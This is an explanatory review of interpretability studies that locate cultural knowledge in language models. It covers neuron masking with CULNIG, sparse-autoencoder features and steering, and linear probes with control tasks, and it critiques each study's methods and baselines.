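*P*(*ū*) − *P*(0) ≈ *ū* × *P*′(*ū*)

The right-hand side is the neuron's activation times its gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

The estimate is accurate only when the curve is fairly straight from *ū* to 0. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer are 2*u* − 3. If the neuron's value is 2, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73. The estimated contribution is 0.79 and the true one is 0.68, which is close enough for ranking. If the neuron's value is 4, the probability is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat, so the estimate is only 0.05, but removing the neuron would cut the probability by 0.95. The method can therefore overlook neurons that matter a lot on questions where the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1.

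Gradients also describe one neuron at a time, so two neurons that back each other up both get low scores.

### How CULNIG selects culture neurons

Yamamoto built a procedure called CULNIG around this estimate. It looks for culture-general neurons, which help with questions about many countries, in four steps:

1. Score every neuron on 12,701 multiple-choice questions from BLEnD about food, work and sport. For each question, take the neuron's highest score at any token. Then add up the questions, giving each a weight equal to the probability of its correct answer.
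2. Subtract the neuron's score on the same items with the question deleted. This penalises neurons that help with multiple choice in general.
3. Keep the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. An attention neuron here is one coordinate of the vectors a head uses to decide where to look and what to copy.
4. Remove any neuron that is also in the top 1% on CountryRC, the reading problems whose answers are country names.

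The weights in the first step are meant to favour questions the model knows well, but questions it answers with near certainty count for little. Other things being equal, the gradient of a probability *P* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). Multiplying by the weight *P* gives *P*²(1 − *P*), which peaks at *P* = 2/3 and falls to zero as *P* approaches 1. Differentiating the logit difference instead would avoid this.

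Subtracting the control score helps. When Yamamoto left out that step, masking the selected neurons in Gemma-3-12B lowered the score on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) to 70.1, compared with 75.1 when the step was included. On QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the score fell to 67.5, compared with 72.8.

The country-name filter matters in some models and hardly at all in others. Based on the percentages in the third step, Gemma-3-12B should have about 8,160 candidates, and its final set has 8,087, so the filter removed only about 70. In Llama-3.1-8B it removed about 700 of 4,980. Masking the unfiltered set cut Llama's CountryRC score from 100% to 0%, while masking the filtered set left it at 96%. Guessing would have given 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers. Some of the neurons that the filter excluded in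 Llama probably do something more basic than recognise country names.

### Masking results in six models

Yamamoto tested the selected neurons on the other benchmarks and on BLEnD questions about education, family and holidays, three subjects not used to select them. The table shows how much masking these neurons changed each score. The numbers in brackets are average changes from masking ten random sets of the same size. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

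| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | −26.3 (−0.7) | −16.1 (−0.8) | −6.5 (−1.0) | −5.6 (−0.1) | −4.6 (−0.5) | −2.6 (+0.1) | +0.6 (+0.2) |
| Gemma-3-27B | −21.4 (+0.8) | −11.6 (−3.0) | −6.5 (−1.6) | −3.5 (−2.4) | −1.6 (−2.5) | −0.6 (−3.9) | +0.6 (−1.1) |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.1 (−0.5) | −19.9 (−0.9) | −7.8 (−0.6) | −4.5 (−0.8) | −6.5 (−0.9) | +4.9 (+0.2) | −1.2 (−0.3) |
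| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.0 (−2.4) | −33.6 (−3.3) | −10.1 (−3.8) | −12.4 (−2.5) | −24.8 (−3.9) | −15.8 (−8.7) | −4.6 (−3.4) |
| Phi-4 | −28.8 (−0.6) | −20.6 (−1.4) | −7.8 (−3.3) | +1.5 (−3.2) | −9.8 (−1.5) | −3.3 (−2.2) | −1.6 (−2.5) |
| Falcon3-10B | −22.5 (−0.3) | −14.9 (−0.7) | −6.5 (−1.2) | +1.2 (−0.6) | −7.9 (−0.8) | −4.3 (−0.4) | −0.2 (0.0) |

The BLEnD result is strong because Gemma-3-12B's fall from 64.2% to 37.9% removed two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, which gives 25%. The neurons also matter beyond English multiple choice. On short-answer questions in the local languages, masking them lowered the models' scores by 5 to 23 points, while masking random neurons lowered scores by at most 4.5.

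The evidence on values is much weaker. WorldValuesBench scores showed a statistically significant drop in only three of the six models. Scores rose slightly in Phi-4 and Falcon3, and the drop in Gemma-3-27B was not significant.

Masking also reduced general ability. The drop on CommonsenseQA was statistically significant in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Llama lost 24.8 points, more than the benchmark's few cultural questions could plausibly explain, and fell below chance on QNLI, so masking seems to have damaged the model broadly. The evidence for culture neurons is stronger in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, where the cultural losses are several times larger than the general ones.

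Random neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons barely affect any given answer and CULNIG selects those that do. A stricter test would score neurons in the same way on general-knowledge questions, mask an equal number of the top scorers, and check whether cultural scores fall less than they do when CULNIG's neurons are masked. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of masking varied widely between random sets, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points on CulturalBench, presumably because a few sets included neurons the whole model depends on.

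### Neurons for single countries

To find neurons for one country, Yamamoto scored all neurons on that country's questions, kept the top 0.3%, and applied the country-name filter. The last step compares a neuron's score for the country, *s*, with its scores for all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD:

*z* = (*s* − mean) / standard deviation

If a neuron scores 0.08 for Iran, and its scores across all 16 places have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its *z* for Iran is 2.5. CULNIG removes neurons with a *z* below 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. If a neuron's scores followed a bell curve, it would exceed the threshold for about five of the 16 places, so an "Iran-specific" neuron can also help with several other countries.

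Yamamoto masked the neurons for each of eight countries and ranked the 16 places by how much their BLEnD scores fell, with rank 1 for the largest drop. The target country had the largest drop, averaged over the six models, for all eight countries. Its average rank was 1.00 for China and South Korea and 1.17 for Indonesia, Mexico and the UK, but 3.50 for Iran.

Masking often caused drops for related places too. Masking Indonesian neurons affected West Java most after Indonesia itself (2.00), and masking Mexican neurons affected Spain most after Mexico (3.83). Yamamoto concludes that related cultures share neurons. Places in the target's region always had larger drops on average than places in other regions, although the difference was tiny for Indonesia (8.97 compared with 9.00) and small for China (8.76 compared with 9.21).

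Part of this pattern may arise because Spain's scores seem easy to disturb in general. Masking Chinese neurons also lowered Spain's scores more than those of any other place except China, giving Spain an average rank of 3.67, compared with 10.83 for South Korea. Across the seven sets of neurons selected for other countries, Spain's average rank was about 5.8, while the middle rank for a non-target place is 9. Spain's position after Mexico is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Ethiopia ranks near the bottom in every case, perhaps because models answer so few questions about it correctly that masking can't lower its score much.

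Masking single-country neurons gave no clear pattern on NormAd. Yamamoto takes this to mean that the neurons capture more about everyday facts than about etiquette and values.

### Why the methods disagree about layers

The neurons CULNIG identifies are mostly in shallow to middle MLP layers in all six models. In Gemma-3-12B, seven of the 48 MLPs (layers 7 and 9 to 14) contain 3,880 of the 8,087 neurons, or 48%. CAPE puts Chinese neurons in the deeper layers of the same model.

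Yamamoto offers a reasonable explanation. Other research suggests that multilingual models convert text into a shared representation in early layers, process its meaning in middle layers, and convert it back into a particular language in late layers. CAPE counts firing on every token, so it may pick up neurons that handle a language's typical words in the early and late layers, while CULNIG uses only the token where a neuron matters most.

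That choice strongly affects which neurons are selected. When Yamamoto averaged a neuron's scores over tokens instead of taking the highest, the selected neurons were mainly in the very early and very late layers, and masking them lowered the BLEnD score only from 64.2 to 59.5. The neurons in the shallow to middle layers clearly matter more for these questions, which is a good reason to prefer CULNIG's result. But the location it gives for the neurons still depends on how the scores are combined.

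The early location is compatible with the patching experiments on Gemma-2-9B, where the stated country took effect between about layers 23 and 30. Those experiments changed only the last token, whereas CULNIG can select a neuron that acts at the country name or at an answer option, long before the information reaches the end of the prompt.

### Needed for the score, or storing the concept?

Masking shows that the model needs a group of neurons to get its usual score, but not that those neurons store cultural knowledge. Suppose a neuron makes all food words more likely whenever a question is about eating. Masking it would lower BLEnD scores for every country, although the neuron has no information about what people in each country eat.

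To find out what the neurons do, Yamamoto examined their scores on individual questions. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12B had a positive score on only 29% of the questions examined, and these were spread over many subjects and countries. The top Iran-specific neuron had a positive score on 38% of the Iranian questions and also scored highly on questions about Azerbaijan. Yamamoto argues that these neurons must encode particular pieces of knowledge, because a neuron that switched the model into a cultural mode would help with most questions.

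The data are evidence against a general switch. But a neuron that helps with unrelated questions about many countries may also respond to several different things, only some of them cultural. Researchers have tried to separate these responses into sparse features, but *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* finds that the country features in early layers mostly respond to country names and nationality words.

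A more direct test would replace the selected neurons' activations instead of deleting them. The researcher could copy their activations from a question about China into the same question about South Korea. If the model then chose mahjong over yutnori, those neurons would carry something that distinguishes the two countries. If the model only became unsure, they might just support answering in general.

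The selection also depends on the benchmark. When Yamamoto repeated the procedure with NormAd's etiquette stories, it selected 7,989 neurons in Gemma-3-12B, of which 1,347 were also in the BLEnD set. That is far more than the roughly 70 expected by chance, but five-sixths of each set is still missing from the other. Masking the 6,740 neurons found only with BLEnD still lowered the NormAd score from 55.4 to 51.1. Yamamoto infers that knowledge and values can share neurons. The score may also have dropped because judging a country's etiquette takes some factual knowledge of the country.

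The often-quoted share of under 1% is partly a product of the cutoffs. CULNIG keeps at most 1% of MLP neurons and 0.2% of attention neurons, so the total could never have exceeded 1%. Yamamoto did check larger cutoffs in Gemma-3-12B:

| MLP neurons kept | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None masked | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| 1% | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
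| 2% | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| 3% | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 |

Beyond 1%, the cultural scores fall more slowly and the general scores fall about as fast, which supports stopping there. But the neurons are ranked by importance, so the later ones were likely to add less anyway. The figures show that a small group of neurons has a large effect on these questions, but not how much cultural knowledge lies outside that group.

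### Fine-tuning with and without the culture neurons

Yamamoto also tested the culture neurons' location without masking. Further training on a new task can make a model forget other things, so if the culture neurons matter, training the parts of the model that contain them should harm cultural knowledge most. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on QNLI and, separately, on MRPC, updating only about 10% of its parameters each time. In one version they updated the seven MLPs with the most culture-general neurons, and in the other they updated parts with none, mainly attention modules along with the MLPs in layers 41 and 43.

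After 600 training steps, both versions of the model had improved on the new task. Scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell in the version where training had changed the MLPs rich in culture neurons, and hardly changed in the other. The result depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Neither version lost cultural knowledge at a third of the original rate, but both did at a higher rate, with the loss coming sooner in the version where the MLPs rich in culture neurons were trained.

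This could help anyone who wants to train a model without eroding what it knows about less documented countries. But it is confounded as evidence of where cultural knowledge is stored, because the two versions differ in depth and module type as well as in culture neurons. MLPs in the shallow to middle layers may hold factual knowledge of every kind. A fairer experiment would compare training MLPs that have many culture neurons with training MLPs at similar depths that have few. It would also test the model on facts unrelated to culture, such as chemistry. If those scores fell just as far, the experiment would have located general knowledge rather than cultural knowledge in particular.

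## Finding cultural features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of "features". Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, which single neurons often don't. Two studies from 2026 looked for SAE features related to culture, then tried to use them to change the model's answers.

### How concepts share neurons

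A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The usual explanation for how it does this is superposition, which *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes as several overlapping features compressed into the same neuron.

Suppose a model represents three concepts with two neurons, giving each concept a direction 120 degrees from the others. Tea is (1, 0), olives are (−0.5, 0.87) and baseball is (−0.5, −0.87). If a text is only about tea, the activation vector is (1, 0). We score each concept by taking the dot product of this vector with the concept's direction, which gives 1 for tea and −0.5 for the other two. If we ignore negative scores, only tea remains.

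If the text mentions tea and olives, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. We still recover the right concepts, but at half strength. If the text mentions all three, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0). So superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. It also makes masking imprecise, because switching off the first neuron disturbs all three concepts.

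### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the model's vector *a* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector as *â*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *a* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*â* = *W*𝒹ₑ꜀ *f* + *b*𝒹ₑ꜀

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*𝒹ₑ꜀ is one feature's direction, and the matching number in *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise:

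loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the features that stay active. For example, if a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (3 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 2.5. Other designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features or by learning a threshold for each one.

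In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the training loss of a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but does not measure whether the features match real concepts.

Both cultural studies used SAEs that other researchers had trained and released. The smallest released dictionary (an SAE's full set of features) for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 coordinates.

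### Choosing features that respond to one culture

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 14 cultures in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their 1,500 questions per country came from BLEnD, NormAd, the World Values Survey and a Pew survey of global attitudes. For each feature and culture, they calculated two scores:

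- Specificity is the feature's average strength on prompts about this culture minus its average on prompts about the other 13.
- The injection effect is its average strength on prompts about this culture minus its average on the same questions with the cultural information removed.

They selected features that scored highly on both. Suppose a feature averages 6.0 on Chinese prompts, 0.5 on the others and 0.4 when the country is missing. Its scores are the differences, 5.5 and 5.6. It could be a feature for Chinese culture, or one that fires only on the word "China", because that word appears in the Chinese prompts and disappears along with the country. The two scores rule out features that respond to a topic, such as sport, but can't distinguish a feature for a culture from one for its name.

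Zou and colleagues then checked whether the same features appeared when a question was reworded. They had ChatGPT write five paraphrases of each question and compared the top features for each version. The overlap was higher than for unrelated statements from different cultures. However, the paraphrases they print keep the country's name, so a feature that responds only to the name would pass this test too.

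The second check compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions. In the last layers, the top five features for a culture had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.25 between the two formats, or about two shared features out of five. The similarity between different cultures was below 0.10. Before about layer 19, different cultures in the same format were more similar than one culture in two formats. Zou and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the format and later layers the culture. This is odd because a feature for the format should be equally strong for all 14 cultures and so have a specificity near zero. The ranking may have depended partly on overall strength. The fill-in-the-blank versions also keep the country's name, so this check has the same weakness as the paraphrases.

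### Removing the features

To test whether the model needs these features, Zou and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream and asked multiple-choice questions. If *d* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is the model's vector, the new vector is:

*x*′ = *x* − (*d* · *x*) *d*

In Gemma-2-9B, removing the top ten features at layer 23 cut accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.31. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the model lost about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. Layers 22 to 26 were the most sensitive, while removing features in layers 0 to 10 or in the last few layers had little effect. Removing ten random features barely changed accuracy at any layer.

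The drop is large, but random features are as weak a control as random neurons, because most SAE features are at or near zero on any given prompt. A fairer control would remove ten features that are equally strong but not specific to any culture.

Zou and colleagues also don't report how the removal affects non-cultural questions. They claim that it "selectively degrades performance on culturally conditioned tasks", but we can't tell whether the loss is selective without a test on a subject such as chemistry. Layers 22 to 26 overlap with the range where patching a stated country took effect in the same model. Here too, the effect could come from how Gemma chooses among labelled options.

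Removing a direction can also damage neighbouring concepts. In the two-neuron example, removing the olive direction from the vector for tea changes it from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.43), although the text never mentioned olives.

The paper identifies layer 4 as the critical layer in Llama-3.1-8B but steers Gemma at layer 25. Layer 4 is an unlikely place for abstract cultural knowledge, and the format check showed no sign of it that early. Removing features there may plausibly stop Llama from processing the country's name instead.

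### Steering with the selected features

Zou and colleagues next tried adding features instead of removing them. For each culture, they averaged the decoder directions of the helpful features, doubled the result, and subtracted the average direction of features linked to wrong answers. This took 50 labelled examples per culture. They compared the method with a prompt that mentions the culture and with layer-level steering, which adds a direction without using an SAE.

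The paper reports the highest average accuracy for SAE steering, but its averages don't match those calculated from the eight cultures in its results. The reported averages may include cultures that the paper doesn't list. The table shows both the reported and calculated averages.

| Method | Llama, reported | Llama, average of the eight | Gemma, reported | Gemma, average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
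| Question alone | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Cultural prompt | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Layer-level steering | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SAE steering | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cultural prompt and SAE steering | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On the recalculated averages, SAE steering does no better than a prompt in Llama and about two points better in Gemma. It still beats layer-level steering in both models. The prompt helps less for Assam and Northern Nigeria, the two cultures with the fewest language resources. In Llama, the prompt lowered both scores by three points, while SAE steering raised them by two and three points.

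### Combining features into Cultural Embeddings

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* uses many more features at once. Its data are short statements about 22 countries, with England, Scotland and the United Kingdom counted separately. About half come from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements from the web. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, under instructions to avoid clichés and the names of countries, nationalities and places.

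The researchers first checked whether the model's vectors distinguish the countries. They had a language model remove national names from the statements, so that "Canadian whisky" became "this whisky", then trained a linear probe to predict the country from the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a macro-F1 of 53.2, compared with 4.5 for guessing. F1 combines the share of a country's statements that the probe identifies with the share of its predictions for that country that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the countries. A perfect score was impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many places.

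The probe scored above 30 at every layer, including the first, where the model has done little processing. Words like "gelato" and "maple syrup" remain in the edited statements and probably explain much of this. The check also used the whole residual stream, so it did not test whether the SAE features carry the same information.

To choose features, the researchers recorded each feature's highest strength in each statement and calculated the mutual information between that strength and the statement's country, which measures how much knowing the strength reduces uncertainty about the country. A breakfast feature that fires equally across countries scores zero, while a baseball feature scores higher. They kept the highest-scoring features that together accounted for 10% of the total mutual information. The strengths of these features in a statement form its Cultural Embedding, and the average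 embedding of a country's statements is the country's prototype.

An invented example from the paper shows how the researchers compare a text with these prototypes. The features are rice, baseball and tea.

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's prototype | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States' prototype | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom's prototype | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| "A warm cup of tea" | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |

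The method subtracts the average prototype from every row, then computes the cosine similarity between the text and each country. The text scores 0.96 for the United Kingdom, −0.28 for Japan and −0.60 for the United States, so the method classifies it as British.

### What the embeddings show about cultural defaults

The researchers applied this measure to creative-writing prompts that name no culture, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. In Gemma-2-9B, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. An even split would give each country about 4.5%.

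This agrees with other evidence of an American default, but the exact shares are less reliable. Even a text with no cultural content has a closest prototype, as the cup of tea example shows. An English story about an astronaut may be closest to the American prototype only because that prototype resembles ordinary English text.

The researchers summarised the imbalance with an index that is zero when all 22 countries have equal shares. It was 0.333 without a country in the prompt and 0.115 when the prompt included "I am from" and a country. With steering, it fell to about 0.05, whether or not the prompt named the country. The comparison with steering is partly circular, because the index is calculated from the same features that steering strengthens.

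### Steering towards rarer cultural content

For each target country, the researchers subtracted the average prototype of the other countries from that country's prototype. They used the SAE decoder to turn the difference into a residual-stream direction, then added it at every layer with a loaded SAE. Two language models judged the responses for faithfulness to the culture and for rarity (how obscure the cultural content was). If the judges disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie.

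In Gemma-2-9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons with "I am from" prompts on faithfulness and lost 24%, while on rarity it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. Thailand gained most from steering alone, with 19 wins and 3 losses on faithfulness. Egypt had 5 wins and 11 losses with steering alone, but 13 wins and 5 losses when the prompt also named the country. The researchers suggest that Egypt's steering vector carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country.

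The way the researchers set the steering strength explains part of the faithfulness result. For each country, they picked the smallest of four strengths whose judged cultural score exceeded that of the "I am from" prompt, provided the text stayed fluent. If they used the same prompts for the comparison, this selection favored their method. The rarity result is more convincing because they didn't select on rarity.

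Still, a high rarity score doesn't prove that steering brought out hidden knowledge. When the model was steered towards India and asked to review an imaginary gadget, it produced a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a "turmeric-infused aroma", and the judges gave it 6 for rarity. They gave an unsteered review of a chai maker 2. For Egypt, the combined method turned the kite story into one about hieroglyphs and the god Horus, which scored higher on both measures than an unsteered story about a boy called Youssef. The judges may be rewarding invention and stereotype. Asking people from each country whether the items exist would answer part of this question.

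Prompting is the study's only baseline for steering, so the study doesn't show that the SAE was necessary. A direction calculated directly from the residual stream might do as well or better. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a model's output language in which the direct method scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3, although the two acted at different layers.

### How far the features depend on the dictionary

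Different SAEs can divide the same information into different features. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several features, so "Indian food" might become separate features for sweets, spices and restaurants. In feature absorption, a specialised feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for olive oil might fire instead of one for Mediterranean food, and the broader feature's inactivity would then be misleading.

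The number of features an SAE keeps active per input also affects how many true features it recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. An SAE that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the known features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge feature splitting but didn't test its effect, since they used one dictionary per model. The Cultural Embeddings study used two dictionary sizes for each model, and in Gemma-2-9B and Llama the smaller one gave the strongest steering results. But memory limits restricted steering with the larger dictionaries to every fourth layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Neither study varied the text used to train the SAE. A dictionary trained on little text about Assam may have no feature for Assamese customs even if the model represents them.

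The Cultural Embeddings study varied the statements used to select features. With CANDLE alone, the procedure selected 4,473 features in Gemma-2-2B, only 888 of which were also selected with the full data. The most informative features were stable, but most of the rest changed.

### Information lost in reconstruction

An SAE never rebuilds the vector exactly, and the missing part may contain what the researcher is looking for. Zou and colleagues mention this risk, but neither cultural study measures how much cultural information is lost. Repeating the 22-country probe on the SAE features would give an estimate, since any drop from 53.2 would reflect information the features miss. The interventions are less affected because adding or subtracting a direction leaves the missing part of the vector in place.

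Arif and colleagues measured how much information sparse autoencoders lose, using prompts that state a false custom, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The model "resists" if it still advises the documented custom. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the reconstruction error at almost every layer was larger than the variation between prompts. They measured how well the features predicted resistance with AUROC, the chance that a resisting case gets a higher score than a non-resisting one, so 0.5 is guessing. All the active features together kept most of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.72 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 for the full activation vector.

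### Names given to features are guesses

Cultural Embeddings interprets its features using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written explanations. Some groupings look sensible. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature described as olives and olive oil production, and one of Russia's leading features is about sanctions.

Other descriptions don't match the cultures their features are linked to. A layer-0 feature described as being about India is one of the top features for Australia and is shared with Canada and Israel. A feature described as being about African countries and geography is a top feature for Thailand. Either the descriptions are wrong or the features respond to something else, and the study doesn't test which. Zou and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by referring to features by number and culture.

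Arif and colleagues identify a feature in Qwen-3.5-27B that tracks whether the model is about to depart from the prompt. The feature was active in 89% of answers that resisted a false custom and 37% of those that didn't. These results would also fit the label "this custom is false", but the results for true customs rule it out. When the stated custom was true, the feature was active in 65% of answers that departed from it and 17% of those that followed it.

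The same feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83 but had little effect on the answer. Switching it on raised resistance from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off changed nothing. A feature that predicts a cultural answer well may therefore only reflect a decision that many other directions encode.

### Country names that pass for culture

The Cultural Embeddings study offers the only direct evidence of how often a feature for a country's name is mistaken for one about its culture. Every CANDLE statement contains the country's name or a variant of it. When the researchers selected features with CANDLE alone, 14.11% came from layer 0, where the model has little information beyond the words themselves. The share fell to 0.17% when they added the generated statements.

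That is an improvement, but the CANDLE half of the data still seems to have included names during feature selection, since the researchers describe removing them only for the probe. They argue that early layers detect names while later ones capture cuisine and institutions, but their lists don't fit this pattern neatly, with "Mexican cuisine" in layer 9 and references to "American" in layer 38. Selecting features from the generated statements alone would be a stricter test, and the data for it already exist.

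## Training a linear probe and comparing it with what the model says

A linear probe tests for cultural information without first splitting the model's vectors into features, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Chelombitko and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers about mythology. They conclude that models usually represent the right culture and then lose it at readout, the step that turns an internal vector into a word.

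### Reading a culture from a name

The probing sentences, such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of the smith of the gods", never named the culture (here, Finnish). Many names take up several tokens, so the researchers averaged the vectors across each name's tokens. For example (with invented numbers), if "Ilmarinen" were two tokens with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2), the probe would receive (2, 3).

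The probe reads the vectors at the name's tokens, which come before the role in the sentence. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so these vectors can't contain anything about the role. The researchers describe the probe as working from the name and the role, but only the name is available to it.

They used a ridge classifier. Let each row of *X* be the vector for one training name, and let *Y* have one column per culture, with a 1 for the right culture and 0 elsewhere. The classifier finds the weights *W* that minimise:

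‖*XW* − *Y*‖² + α‖*W*‖²

The exact solution is *W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*. The α*I* term keeps the weights small, and the researchers set α to 1. For a new vector *x*, the product *xW* gives one score per culture, and the culture with the highest score is the prediction.

Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It gives culture *k* the score *sₖ* = *wₖ* · *x* + *bₖ* and turns the scores into probabilities:

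*P*(*k* | *x*) = exp(*sₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

Both classifiers separate any two cultures with a flat boundary, which is why they count as linear.

Accuracy on the training names means very little. The vectors have thousands of coordinates and the study has only 270 entries, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. The researchers therefore divided the entries into five parts, trained on four (216 entries) and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been tested once. They trained a separate probe at every layer and reported the best layer, which biases the reported accuracy slightly upward because some layers score well by chance.

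Holding out entries is not enough if names repeat. Loki and Baldr each fill three Norse roles, and 12 of the 27 Norse entries share a name with another. Because the name comes first, entries with the same name have the same vector. If one is in the training set and another in the test set, the probe can get the second right by memorizing that vector. The five parts are balanced by culture, which does not keep repeated names together.

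Other repeats lower the score because they give the same vector two correct labels. Apollo, Prometheus, Orpheus, Semele and Deucalion appear in both the Greek and Roman lists. Grouping entries by name when splitting the data, and leaving out names that belong to two cultures, would fix both problems.

### Shuffled labels, spelling and control tasks

The easiest check is to shuffle the culture labels and retrain the probe. In the mythology study, the best probe trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.12 and 0.15 for each model, slightly above the 0.10 expected from guessing, probably because the researchers again chose the layer with the best score. The probes trained on the real labels scored far higher, so they had detected some regularity, but it could have been as simple as spelling.

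The spelling baseline of 0.60 comes from a classifier trained on sequences of two to four letters in the romanised names. It scored 0.80 with names in their native scripts, because Greek and Chinese characters reveal the answer, so the researchers used romanised names for the probes. The probes beat the romanised baseline by an average of 0.19. The margin was statistically significant in every one of the 18 models except Gemma-4-E2B, which scored 0.61.

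Even this margin does not come entirely from knowledge of mythology. The spelling classifier learned what Finnish names look like from about 22 examples, whereas the language model has probably read a great deal of Finnish and could recognise "Joukahainen" as Finnish without knowing any story about him. Giving the trained probe ordinary surnames would test this. If it labels Korhonen as Finnish and Papadopoulos as Greek, it is at least partly detecting the language of the name.

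Layer 0 is another baseline, because the probe's input there is only the average of the token embeddings. The probe scored between 0.48 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.53, so the later layers add about 26 points. Some of that gain may come from combining tokens into words, which is not necessarily cultural processing.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a control task that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

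They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4).

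A control task would also show whether repeated names raise the probe's score in the mythology study. It would assign each distinct name a random culture, so Loki would have the same label in all three entries. The probe can't predict a random label for a name that appears only once, so any score clearly above chance would come from repeated names. An ordinary shuffle of the labels can miss this because it may give Loki a different label in each entry.

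A probe that used only spelling would have high selectivity, because typical Finnish endings help with new Finnish names but not with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors really encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the use of random labels. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

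A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer, which happens more often with early states. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so its probe can still use position. For mythology, the researcher could shuffle cultures only among names that the spelling classifier assigns to the same culture. Any advantage over that control would have to come from information beyond what the classifier gets from spelling.

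### Erasing the information to see whether it matters

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can test this with amnesic probing, in which they erase that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

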